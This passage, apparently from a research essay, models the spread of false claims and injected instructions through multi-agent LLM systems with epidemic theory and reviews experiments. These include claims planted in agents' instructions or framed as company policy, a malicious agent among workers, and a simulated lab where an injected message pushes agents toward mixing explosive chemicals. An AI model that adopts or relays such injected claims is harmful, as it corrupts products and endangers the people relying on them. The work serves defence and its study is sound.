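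In the same simulations, on a network where nodes had similar numbers of links, random immunization ended the infection at about 38.5% immunity, and targeting the best-connected nodes did no better. On a map of 6,313 parts of the Internet, which has large hubs, immunizing a random quarter of the nodes cut the infected share by less than half, while immunizing a very small number of the best-connected ones removed the persistent infection.

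### Rules for choosing agents

The simplest rule is to harden the agents with the most links, meaning those with the highest **degree**. It requires only a link count for each agent, but it ignores where the links lead, so ten links to agents that nobody reads count as much as ten links to supervisors. When several hubs share the same neighbours, the rule also protects the same region repeatedly. Recounting the links after each choice, with the hardened agents left out, reduces this overlap.

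**Betweenness** ranks each agent by how many of the shortest paths between other agents pass through it. It can find an agent with few connections that is the only link between two departments, which ranking by degree would miss. It requires a map of the whole network and assumes that claims take the shortest route. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues count it among the most effective targeting strategies. They also describe a scheme for the SIR model that splits the network into pieces of roughly equal size and needs far fewer immunized nodes than ordinary targeting.

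Betweenness is the most suitable measure where a program routes messages. *Traffic-driven Epidemic Spreading in Finite-size Scale-Free Networks* (Meloni, Arenas and Moreno, 2009) models infections that travel with routed traffic. In that model, the epidemic threshold depends on the average betweenness and the average of its square, rather than on the same averages for degree, and it falls as traffic increases. Two agents with equal numbers of links can therefore pose very different risks if one relays most of the messages.

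**Eigenvector-based choice.** Since R is proportional to ρ, a developer could look directly for the agents whose removal lowers ρ most. Testing every possible group takes too long in a large network. Tong, Prakash and colleagues (2010), in *On the Vulnerability of Large Graphs*, introduced a shortcut called NetShield. It starts from the leading eigenvector, which gives every agent *i* a value *u*ᵢ, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. The score of a group is

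2ρ Σ*u*ᵢ² − Σ*a*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ

with both sums running over the group, and *a*ᵢⱼ equal to 1 if agents *i* and *j* have a link. The second sum corrects for links between chosen agents, which the first counts twice. NetShield builds the group by adding the agent that raises the score most at each step.

In the software team, the supervisor scores 3, and hardening it lowers ρ by exactly 3. A worker scores 0.33, but hardening one lowers ρ by only 0.17, so the scores are more reliable for ranking agents than for predicting how far ρ will fall. Scores based on the leading eigenvector can also miss whole parts of the network. Suppose the developer runs a second, separate team with one supervisor and eight workers. The leading eigenvector is zero throughout that team because the larger team has the higher ρ. After NetShield picks the first supervisor, every remaining agent scores zero, including the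 second supervisor, whose team now keeps ρ at 2.83. Recalculating the eigenvector after each choice fixes this but takes more computation.

**k-core.** To find the core of a network, one repeatedly removes agents with at most one link until no such agents are left. The process then repeats with two links, then three, and so on. The agents that are removed last form the core. *Identification of influential spreaders in complex networks* (Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues, 2010) found that an infection starting in the core often spreads further than one starting from a hub at the edge. That finding concerns where a claim does most damage when it enters, not whose protection would stop it. Core agents also tend to be linked to one another, so the benefits of protecting several of them overlap. In the star, all ten agents receive the same rank, because removing the workers leaves the supervisor with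 no links.

**Collective influence.** Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, look for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into small fragments. An agent's score is its number of links minus one, multiplied by the sum of the same quantity over all agents a fixed number of steps away. After removing the agent with the highest score, they recalculate the scores. The method can find agents with few links that connect several hubs, and it needs only information about the network within a few steps of each agent. But every agent in the star scores zero at a distance of one step, because each worker has only one link, which makes its links minus one zero. The underlying theory also ignores claims that go straight back to the agent they came from, which is the only way a claim can keep circulating in the software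 team.

**Acquaintance immunization.** *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed a rule that works without a map of the network. It picks a random node, then immunizes a random one of that node's contacts. A node with 400 links can be reached through any of 400 neighbours, so the rule often selects hubs. In the software team, it selects the supervisor 90% of the time, compared with 10% for picking an agent directly at random.

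Cohen and colleagues found that this rule needed to cover only about 25% of nodes on scale-free networks where random immunization would have to cover nearly all of them. It takes many queries, since queries to different nodes often return the same hubs. Immunizing a node only after queries to at least two others have returned it lowers the required coverage further. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) proposes another rule based on local information and finds it nearly as efficient as targeting the hubs directly.

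An agent platform could use its message logs to choose the contacts with whom an agent exchanges the most messages. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that favouring strong links in this way outperforms the ordinary version.

### Why the best first choice may not belong in the best group

The rules can disagree in a slightly larger team of thirteen agents. One top supervisor is linked both ways to three team leads, and each lead is linked both ways to three workers. With the same β and δ as before, ρ is √6 and R is 1.47.

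| Rule | Information needed | First choice, ten-agent team | First choice, thirteen-agent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of links per agent | Supervisor | A team lead |
| Betweenness | Full map | Supervisor | Top supervisor |
| NetShield | Full map | Supervisor | Top supervisor |
| k-core | Full map | No preference | No preference |
| Collective influence (one step) | Links near each agent | No preference | Top supervisor |
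| Acquaintance | One named contact per query | Supervisor (90% of queries) | A team lead (77% of queries) |

If the developer can harden only one agent, the top supervisor is the best choice, because hardening it lowers R to 1.04, compared with 1.34 for a team lead. If the developer can harden three, the three leads are the best choice, because hardening them cuts every link in the network and brings R to 0. NetShield adds one agent at a time, so it would choose the top supervisor and then two leads. The third lead would still be linked to its three workers, and R would still be 1.04. A team of this size has only 286 possible groups of three, so a developer can test them all.

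### Agents that read many and agents that many read

Human contact usually runs both ways. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) points out that people who spread a disease widely because they meet many others are also "super receivers", likely to catch it early, whereas people who are simply more infectious may not be. An agent, however, can be read by many others without reading any of them, or the reverse.

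Suppose the software team gains an auditor and a search agent. The auditor reads all ten original agents, but no agent reads it. The search agent reads only the web, and all ten original agents read it. Each has as many links as the supervisor has in one direction. Yet hardening either one leaves R at exactly 1.8, because the auditor never passes a claim on and the search agent never picks one up from another agent.

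The leading right and left eigenvectors of the link matrix separate these roles. An agent's entry in the right eigenvector, *v*ᵢ, is proportional to the sum of the entries of the agents it reads, and measures how exposed the agent is once a claim is spreading. Its entry in the left eigenvector, *w*ᵢ, is proportional to the sum of its readers' entries, and measures how much further spread the agent will cause by adopting the claim. The auditor has a *v* of 4, higher than the supervisor's 3, but a *w* of 0. The search agent has a *v* of 0 and a *w* of 4.

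The effect of hardening on R depends on the product of the two. Hardening agent *i* with strength *e* multiplies its row of the matrix by 1 − *e*. For a small change to a matrix, the change in its leading eigenvalue is the left eigenvector times the change times the right eigenvector, divided by the product of the two eigenvectors. Applied to that row, this gives

relative fall in R ≈ *e* × *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σⱼ*w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

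Hardening can also make an agent less likely to pass a claim on, instead of less likely to adopt it. This changes a column of the matrix instead of a row and gives the same result. The fraction is 1/2 for the supervisor and 1/18 for each worker. The formula is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate for weak hardening but less accurate as hardening gets stronger. At *e* = 0.5, it gives an R of 1.35 for a hardened supervisor, while the true value is 1.27.

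The product is above zero only for agents on the loops that sustain the spread. This agrees with Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, who report that in directed networks, immunizing nodes in the largest group whose members can all reach one another reduces both the chance of a major epidemic and its size.

The search agent is worth protecting even though it has no effect on R. If it brings back a false claim, it exposes ten agents in one round and convinces three of them on average.

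### A chain without loops

In a one-way chain, every agent's product is zero, so the eigenvectors can't be used to rank the agents. The developer can instead calculate the average number of adoptions directly. Suppose a false claim is now equally likely to start at any agent in the earlier five-agent chain, where the adoption probability is 0.9 per link. A claim leads to an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 4.10 adoptions if it starts at the first agent, and 1 if it starts at the last. The mean over the five starting points is 2.63.

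A fully hardened agent neither starts a claim nor passes one on. The table shows what happens when the developer hardens one agent.

| Hardened agent | Mean adoptions, random start | Mean adoptions, worst start | Chance that the last agent adopts, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.63 | 4.10 | 82% |
| First | 1.81 | 3.44 | 69% |
| Second | 1.32 | 2.71 | 54% |
| Third | 1.16 | 1.90 | 38% |
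| Fourth | 1.32 | 2.71 | 20% |
| Fifth | 1.81 | 3.44 | 0% |

Hardening the middle agent reduces the total most, because it leaves two short pieces of equal length. The middle agent also has the highest betweenness. The first agent comes before all the others, but hardening it does not stop errors that start later in the chain.

The last column leads to different advice. If only the finished product matters, the developer should harden the last agent, even though this leaves the other four as exposed as before. If false claims enter only through documents that the first agent reads, hardening that agent stops all of those claims. The right choice therefore depends on where claims enter and which adoptions cause harm, and a map of links shows neither.

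### An attacker who knows which agents are protected

Ordinary errors aren't aimed at a particular agent, but an attacker can look for the best unprotected entry point. To prepare for an attacker, the developer should compare the worst cases, shown in the third column of the table. In the chain, hardening the middle agent is still the best choice. The worst case is then 1.90 adoptions on average, compared with 2.71 or more for any other choice.

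In some networks, the value of hardening an agent depends on whether errors are accidental or planted by an attacker. Suppose a developer runs two identical ten-agent teams and can harden only one supervisor. Half of all accidental errors start in the protected team, where they can't spread. An attacker who knows about the protection will always choose the other team, so the hardened supervisor gives no protection against this attacker. If the developer picks the supervisor at random and keeps the choice secret, the attacker hits the protected team half the time, just as accidental errors do.

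Attackers can also interfere with the selection. If a platform hardens the accounts with the most links, an attacker can create accounts that link to one another and use up the budget. Cohen and colleagues expected acquaintance immunization to be harder to manipulate because it relies on what others report about a node rather than on the node's own claims. They also suggested adding some randomness by occasionally skipping a named contact or immunizing a randomly chosen node directly. Both measures help less where one person can register many accounts and have them name each other.

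Hardening a hub also does not help if the hub is the attacker, because hardening makes an agent harder to mislead, and an attacker spreads the false claim on purpose. The developer must instead harden the agents that read the hub's messages or remove the hub's links.

### Do real agent networks have large hubs?

The largest body of public evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum, opened in January 2026, where AI agents write the posts and comments. Researchers can't see who reads what, so they use comments as a substitute. Most researchers draw a link from the commenter to the author, but a false claim would mostly travel from author to commenter, since the commenter has presumably read the post. An author with 400 commenters therefore has at least 400 readers.

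By this measure, Moltbook has hubs. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) mapped 17,417 agents a few days after the launch and found that a tenth of them received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagements over 30 days. It also estimated how quickly the share of agents with a given number of links falls as that number increases. The estimated exponents, from 1.95 to 2.83, lie almost entirely in the range where the epidemic threshold disappears in very large networks.

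Hou and Ji also found that the hubs mostly interact with agents that have few links. In theory, this pattern offers no protection, because *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* proves that the epidemic threshold vanishes whether hubs connect mainly to each other or to nodes with few links.

However, those results apply to links that run both ways, and links on Moltbook seldom do. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 1% of comment links ran both ways. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 3.3%, compared with 22–60% on human platforms, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found 19.7%. All three figures are low, although the papers define two-way links differently, and Price and colleagues counted only direct comments on posts, with no more than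 100 per post, which would hide some return links. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91.4% of authors never return to their own threads, so a false claim in a comment would rarely reach the author of the post.

For randomly mixing agents with one-way links, ⟨*k*²⟩ in the formula for R is replaced by an average over all agents of the number each agent reads multiplied by the number that read it. An agent with an enormous audience adds little to this average if it reads almost nobody. Price and colleagues found no overlap between the 20 agents that ranked highest for attracting comments and the 20 that ranked highest for making them. The account Senator_Tommy had 288 commenters and had commented on 12 agents, while eudaemon_0 had 423 commenters and had commented on 401. eudaemon_0 had about one and a half times as many commenters, but its product is 49 times as large. If comments are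 a fair guide to reading, a defender who wants to lower R should start with accounts like eudaemon_0, and a list ranked by audience alone would mix them with accounts that contribute far less to R.

Every study finds hubs, but other properties of the network are less certain. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes a fragmented network with long paths and little clustering, meaning that an agent's contacts seldom interact with each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports short paths and high clustering. Betweenness depends on these features, so a ranking based on it could change a great deal with the method used to map the network.

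The hubs may not last either. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the forum until October 2026. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold, so a list of hubs from February would have been of little use by autumn. The paper also cites an investigation in which the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. If one person runs many accounts from the same instructions, changing those instructions could harden them all.

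A claim that reaches many agents is not necessarily adopted by many of them. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, found that ten agents had written 24% of the political propaganda posts, but 69% of the comments under such posts were neither political nor propaganda. The comments therefore provide little evidence that other agents repeated the message, though some may have accepted it without commenting.

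The most widely read source on Moltbook is an instruction file on the forum's server. Agents fetch it every 30 minutes by default and follow it step by step, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. When the forum's operators changed hard rules in such files, the agents' behaviour shifted at once. A false statement in that file would reach more agents than any post could, but a ranking of agents would leave the file out because it isn't an agent.

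Work teams are simpler because the developer chooses the links between agents and can usually see the hub without calculating anything. But a diagram of the team may leave out a shared file. If all ten agents in the software team also read and write a common notes file, and each treats the notes as it would a direct message, every agent in effect reads every other, and R rises from 1.8 to 5.4. Hardening the supervisor then lowers R only to 4.8, although it was enough to stop the spread when the workers had no direct links to each other.

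## Does protecting well-connected agents work in experiments with language models?

The case for hardening hubs first has so far rested on calculations and simulated epidemics, in which every exposure follows the same rule. Experiments with language models show fairly clearly that a false claim does more damage when it starts at a hub, but there is much less evidence that hardening a hub prevents more damage than putting the same effort into other agents.

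### False claims that start at a hub

Xie and colleagues tested how the starting position of a false claim affects its spread in their two star frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. Each team had a supervisor and three workers. They added the claim to one agent's standing instructions and measured how many agents adopted it. When the claim started with the supervisor, all agents adopted it in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, 15.9% adopted it in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

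The ratios between these figures, 6.3 and 10.3, overstate the effect of position. In a team of four, a worker that adopts the claim and convinces nobody makes up 25% of the agents, so perfect containment would give a ratio of 4. Averages below 25% suggest that in many runs even the seeded worker did not assert the claim. This may be partly because the supervisor in LangGraph decides which worker acts next, and a worker it never calls writes nothing.

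A single adoption probability for every link also doesn't easily explain the low figures for workers. At the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to attacks on LangGraph, a β of 0.47 and a δ of 0, the supervisor has a 96% chance of adopting a claim within five rounds if a worker keeps asserting it, and the other workers would soon adopt it from the supervisor. But the whole team can have adopted the claim in at most 9.7% of the runs, because each such run counts as 100% in the average. The attacks used different claims and inserted them differently, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, workers may well adopt claims from a supervisor more easily than it adopts claims from them, since their job is to follow its instructions.

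This would change the calculation for the ten-agent software team. If the supervisor still convinces each worker with probability 0.3 per round, but a worker convinces the supervisor with probability only 0.03, R falls from 1.8 to 0.57. The claim would then die out without any hardening. But an error that starts with the supervisor would still mislead as many workers in the first round as before.

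A supervisor like this mainly needs protection from its own mistakes and from false claims in outside documents. If each of the four LangGraph agents were equally likely to introduce an error, the supervisor's errors would account for 77% of all adoptions. In CrewAI, the share would be 68%. Checking what the supervisor writes could prevent these adoptions, but making it more sceptical of its workers wouldn't.

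The 100% figure also depends on how the claim entered the system. An agent has more reason to trust its standing instructions than a message. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as a message, and it corrupted the final product in no more than 11.7% of undefended LangGraph runs on any type of task. When they presented the claim as company policy or as approved by an administrator, it corrupted every final product. A hub that accepts a false claim spreads it widely, but it may reject the claim.

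### Are networks with hubs more vulnerable?

Researchers have also compared whole networks. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) credit *NetSafe* (2024, published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2025) with pioneering the study of how network structure makes agents vulnerable. Later experiments disagree about which structure makes them most vulnerable.

Miao and colleagues compromised three agents in a chain, a tree, a star and a random network, all built on GPT-4o-mini. They measured how often six kinds of attack succeeded after three rounds. Without a defence, three of the six succeeded most often in the star, two in the random network and one in the chain. When attackers planted instructions in the agents' prompts for common-sense questions, the success rate was 50.3% in the star and 33.0% in the tree. When attackers exploited the agents' tools, they succeeded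 slightly less often in the star than in the chain or the tree.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, placed one malicious agent among six workers and compared five network arrangements on four sets of questions. On average, accuracy fell most in the star, by 24.5 percentage points, and least in the ring, by 19.1. But the star had the largest average drop only because of one set of true-or-false questions, on which it lost 41.3 points. On the other three sets it lost an average of 18.9, less than the chain, the tree or the fully linked network.

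The results that look worst for hubs are Jamshidi's, from the study of six agents in which a defence lowered R. These are the figures under attack:

| Network of six agents | R, undefended | R, defended | Unsupported claims, undefended | Unsupported claims, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | 0.61 | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Every agent linked | 1.13 | 0.81 | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| Scale-free | 1.21 | 0.92 | 13.9% | 8.6% |

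In a connected network of six agents, each agent has between one and five neighbours, so "scale-free" can only mean here that one or two agents have more links than the rest. A network this small can't contain the very large hubs that push the epidemic threshold towards zero.

Epidemic theory also predicts a different order. The spectral radius is 2.24 for a six-agent star and 5 for a fully linked network of six. Adding links never lowers the spectral radius, so if β and δ are the same everywhere, no six-agent network can have a higher R than the fully linked one.

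Jamshidi calculates R differently, by adding up each agent's probabilities of adopting a claim from the agents it reads and averaging these sums over all agents. Even by this measure, a network with fewer links can have a higher R only if the average adoption probability per link is higher. Part of the higher R in the scale-free network may come from Jamshidi's formula for that probability, which includes a term for structural influence in the network. The difference in unsupported claims is a more direct measurement, but it is only 1.3 percentage points.

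Jamshidi's defence acts on agents that make many unsupported claims, whatever their position in the network, so its results aren't evidence for protecting hubs first either. It lowered R from 1.21 to 0.92 in the scale-free network, a fall of 24%, compared with 28% in the fully linked network and 29% in the ring. This suggests that a defence can bring R below 1 in a network with hubs without targeting them.

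### Checking only what hubs write

Xie and colleagues came closer to testing the protection of hubs. They built a program that intercepts every message, splits it into individual claims and compares each claim with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that follow from the record pass through. Claims that contradict it go back to the sender for rewriting. For claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts, the developer can choose one of three policies:

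- **Speed** labels the claims as uncertain and passes them on.
- **Balanced** verifies uncertain claims from hubs, using a knowledge base and a language model, and labels the rest.
- **Strict** verifies all of them.

The researchers define hubs by function, as agents that combine, summarise or decide, instead of by their number of links.

On average, checking only hubs seems to save many tokens, the units of text that language models process, with little loss of protection. The final product was free of the false claim in 93% of runs under Balanced and 94% under Strict. For each usable product without the false claim, Balanced used about 30,800 tokens and Strict used about 57,600.

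Results differed greatly between the three frameworks in the test, which the averages don't show. The table gives the mean over three kinds of attack: a bare false claim, one presented as company policy, and one presented as an urgent security fix.

| Framework | Policy | Runs without the false claim in the final product | Tokens per safe product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | Speed | 93.6% | 16,500 |
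| | Balanced | 95.3% | 23,800 |
| | Strict | 98.3% | 51,500 |
| AutoGen (all read one conversation) | Speed | 98.3% | 30,700 |
| | Balanced | 97.2% | 30,800 |
| | Strict | 99.7% | 79,500 |
| LangGraph (star) | Speed | 76.4% | 14,500 |
| | Balanced | 86.1% | 38,600 |
| | Strict | 84.7% | 38,800 |

In AutoGen, Balanced used almost exactly as many resources as Speed, so the program must have verified very few claims from hubs. In LangGraph, it used as many as Strict, which suggests that nearly all the uncertain claims came from agents that counted as hubs. Neither framework therefore provides a real comparison between checking hubs and checking everyone. The large average saving comes from a chain and a group chat, not from the star, where in theory the choice of agent matters most.

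MetaGPT is the only framework in which Balanced fell clearly between the other two policies. Verifying the hubs' claims raised the share of clean products by 1.7 percentage points for an extra 7,300 tokens. Verifying the other agents' claims as well added 3.1 points for another 27,700 tokens. Per token, checks on hubs were about twice as effective as checks on the other agents. But each policy had only 360 runs, so the 1.7 points amount to six runs.

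The LangGraph results show that checking a hub can be worthwhile. When the attacker presented the false claim as company policy, Balanced raised the share of clean products from 58.3% to 85.8%. It made almost no difference against the other two attacks, and it used more than two and a half times as many tokens as Speed. Xie and colleagues didn't test a policy that verified the same number of claims from randomly chosen agents, so the gain could come from checking more claims rather than from checking the hub.

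### Auditing the best-connected agents

Wang and colleagues did include a comparison with random choice. Their defence, MAS-Shield, scores each agent by adding its degree, betweenness and closeness (how few steps separate it from the other agents). It audits the 30% of agents with the highest scores. In each audit, three randomly chosen small models check the agent's answer, and if any of them objects, a panel of larger models votes on the answer. When the audit finds an error, the system also checks the agents that supplied the audited agent with information.

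In the main test, with six workers and six auditors, Wang and colleagues report that the malicious worker lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 percentage points and that MAS-Shield restored 19.8 of them. The averages in their table of individual results are 22.1 and 20.4, so the proportion of lost accuracy restored is nearly the same.

This recovery must come mostly from the auditing itself rather than from choosing well-connected agents. In a ring or a fully linked network, every agent has the same score, yet MAS-Shield recovered about 92% of the lost accuracy in the ring and 91% in the fully linked network, compared with 92% in the star.

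Wang and colleagues also audited randomly chosen agents, and then all agents, to separate the effect of choosing which agents to audit from the effect of auditing itself. The figures below are for their common-sense questions.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Attack, no defence | Random agents audited | Top-scoring agents audited | All agents audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 91.8% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
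| Chain | 91.5% | 67.9% | 87.7% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Tree | 90.7% | 65.3% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Ring | 88.9% | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Every agent linked | 90.9% | 68.8% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |

Auditing the top-scoring agents instead of randomly chosen ones gained 5.1 percentage points in the star, 2.9 in the chain and the tree, and less than 0.4 in the two networks where all agents score alike. Epidemic theory predicts this pattern, which is the best evidence here that an agent's position matters for defence as well as for attack. In the star, auditing the top-scoring agents also worked almost as well as auditing every agent.

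The size of the advantage is less certain. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, but some of their other results indicate how much the figures vary. In the ring, for instance, the defended agents scored 0.9 points higher under one attack than with no attack. A gap of 5.1 points is much larger than that, but a gap of 2.9 points from one set of questions is weaker evidence.

Random auditing also worked better than expected if it helped only when it picked the malicious agent. Thirty per cent of six agents is about two, and two agents picked at random include the malicious one a third of the time, yet random auditing recovered 96% of the lost accuracy in the fully linked network. This may be because an audit also checks the agent's sources, and every agent in that network reads the malicious one. Or the random version may have audited more than two agents. Wang and colleagues don't state how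 many it audited, so the comparison doesn't establish that auditing hubs works better than auditing the same number of random agents.

When there was no attack, MAS-Shield added 13.9% to the running time, while a defence based on majority voting added 48.0%. MAS-Shield audits fewer agents and uses smaller models for most checks, and these figures don't show how much each contributes to the difference.

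### Cutting off the centre of a star

A developer can also contain a hub by stopping its messages. BlindGuard, a defence by Miao and colleagues, flags the three agents whose replies differ most in meaning from those of the rest of the group, then removes their outgoing links. It doesn't choose agents by how many links they have.

In one run on a star network, BlindGuard wrongly flagged the harmless agent at the centre. A compromised agent at the edge had already sent the central agent a wrong answer, but once flagged, the central agent could no longer forward it, and the attack stopped there. Epidemic theory predicts the same result for a star. However, the run covered only one question, and Miao and colleagues describe it as a case study. It does not measure the effect of protecting hubs.

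BlindGuard also worked best in the star network in the wider results. When agents answering common-sense questions were attacked through their prompts, it reduced the attack success rate from 50.3% to 22.0% in the star, a larger drop than in the chain, tree or random network. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the benefit of isolating a compromised centre. But BlindGuard was also better at identifying compromised agents in the star, where it ranked a compromised agent above a harmless one 86% of the time, compared with 75% to 80% in the other networks. This could explain part of the larger drop.

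Silencing central agents does little harm in these experiments because each agent can answer a multiple-choice question alone, and the group can choose an answer by majority vote. On one set of questions, with no attack, accuracy was at least 88.3% with BlindGuard, compared with 90% for undefended agents. By contrast, the workers in the software team would have no instructions if their supervisor could no longer send messages.

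Xie and colleagues measured this kind of drawback by counting how often a defence left a product that was both usable and free of the false claim. AGrail, one of the defences they tested on LangGraph, replaces suspicious messages with a placeholder. When the attacker presented the claim as company policy, AGrail kept it out of the final product in 90% of runs, but none of those runs ended with a usable product.

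### How to test hub hardening fairly

Wang and colleagues' comparison has the right basic form because it keeps the attack and auditing method the same and changes only which agents are chosen. A stronger version would also hold the amount of auditing constant and turn off the checks on an audited agent's sources, so that any difference in results came only from which agents were chosen.

Auditing the same number of agents can take different numbers of tokens. In LangGraph, the supervisor and a worker take turns, so the supervisor writes about half of all messages and each of the three workers writes about a sixth. If messages are equally long, auditing the supervisor takes as many tokens as auditing all three workers. In a team where every agent writes one message per round, auditing the supervisor takes no more tokens than auditing one worker. The experiment should therefore audit the same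 number of tokens in each group instead of the same number of agents.

It would need at least four groups:

- no hardening
- hardening spent on hubs
- the same budget spent on randomly chosen agents
- the same budget spread thinly over every agent

The last group matters because weaker protection for everyone can also bring R below 1, as it does in the ten-agent team.

The network should have more than six agents. In a star of six, a random choice of two agents to protect includes the centre a third of the time, so the random group accidentally gets much of the benefit of targeting. In a network of 30 agents with three hubs, a random choice of three misses every hub 72% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran MAS-Shield with up to 40 agents, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

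The researchers should also run separate tests with the claim seeded in hubs, in workers and in outside documents. If the malicious agent is the hub, auditing the hub catches the attacker directly, so the test doesn't show whether auditing would stop an honest hub from relaying someone else's claim. In each test, the researchers should record whether the seeded agent actually asserts the claim, which would avoid the ambiguity in the worker figures for CrewAI and LangGraph.

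The experiment would also need about 600 independent questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Wang and colleagues' star network. Detecting the smaller differences in the chain and the tree would take nearly 2,000, although giving every group the same questions could reduce that number. The main outcomes should be the number of agents that adopt the claim and the share of products that are both correct and usable.

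If hubs seldom accept claims from workers, as the LangGraph figures suggest, hardening hubs could help a great deal when an error is seeded in a hub but little when it is seeded in a worker. In that case, a developer should put more effort into checking what the supervisor writes before its workers read it than into making the supervisor sceptical of what they report.

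## How can one agent be hardened, and what does it cost?

The calculations so far represent hardening by a single number, *e*, the share of adoptions it prevents. To harden an agent, a developer can add a warning to its instructions, put an example of refusing bad input into its memory, have it check claims as they arrive, or fine-tune the underlying model, which means training it further on chosen examples.

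Warnings, remembered refusals and fine-tuning all lower β, the chance that one exposure leads to adoption. Checking each claim on arrival and rejecting the false ones also lowers β, while rechecking claims already adopted raises δ. Looking facts up before any peer mentions them protects an agent for as long as the facts stay in its context. In the model of Niu and colleagues, an agent that looks up the relevant fact at rate *v* and loses it at rate ω has no correction available for a share ω/(*v* + ω) of the time. If *v* = ω for every agent, that share is one half, and R halves.

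### Warnings and remembered refusals

In the three-agent debates of *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, a one-sentence warning about unreliable context recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the agents voted, and up to 28 when the last speaker's answer decided the outcome. When the extra passage was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting.

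Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drawback in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and an engineer that operates a robot. After the agents had processed two ordinary messages, the researchers sent one of the other five an instruction to mix chemicals that would explode. A run ended when an agent ordered the robot to mix them, when the agents stopped writing to one another, or when they reached a message limit. The researchers ran each defence 36 times on each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

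Every agent in a run received the same defence. Passive instructions told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and active instructions also told them to counteract the spread. A "vaccine" was an invented memory of receiving a malicious request and refusing it. In the active version, the agent also remembered alerting its colleagues. The remembered requests were unrelated to explosives. In one, someone asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a given address.

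In a separate experiment, the researchers gave unusual but harmless instructions to agents with realistic message histories and counted how often the agents followed them.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
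| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "security tax" in the title is the loss of cooperation, and on average only the instructions caused it. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it followed only 16.7% of harmless instructions, down from 91.7%. A passive vaccine also prevented every explosion with that model and left its cooperation unchanged. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half its runs with or without the same vaccine. Both kinds of instruction seemed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. A developer can't assume that a defence tested on one model will work on another.

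The table doesn't give *e* directly. The active vaccine prevented 57% of explosions, but an explosion may require several agents to follow the instruction. If two agents in a row had to follow it, an *e* of about 0.35 would produce that result. Some of the benefit may also have come from warnings that vaccinated agents sent to other agents. Following odd instructions is also only a rough stand-in for accepting true claims from a peer.

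### Acting on a claim without trusting it

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off with the same kind of task. They wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. A model first rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale. It then received a user's request to act on the notice, along with simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendar changes.

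Without any defence, the five models acted on between 27% and 99% of the false notices that they had rated 3 or lower. An agent that acts on a claim has adopted it, even if it expresses doubts. A developer who measures hardening by how sceptical the agents sound could therefore badly overestimate *e*.

Asking the models for a rating also reduced harmful actions, which rose by an average of 15 percentage points when Kanaan and colleagues left that step out. Asking for a rating therefore hardens an agent and takes little effort, and an agent that isn't asked for one will be easier to mislead than these tests suggest.

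The researchers then added a short warning before the rating. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | False notices acted on, before and after warning | Genuine notices acted on, before and after warning | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% | 0.28 |
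| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% | 0.76 |

Longer messages, which combined the warning with examples of misleading text and refutations, did not outperform the plain warning on any model. In the laboratory results, the active vaccine prevented more explosions on average than either kind of instruction, without reducing cooperation. These findings may not conflict, because the vaccine shows the agent a record of itself refusing, while the longer messages explain what is wrong with someone else's text. Neither group of researchers tested the other's method.

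Before any warning, Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false request for credentials or payments but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, locations and procedures. The software team's wrong pandas version resembles those notices. "Version 2" doesn't look like a scam, so general suspicion helps little, and the agent has to compare the claim with the project's files.

### Fine-tuning on labelled falsehoods

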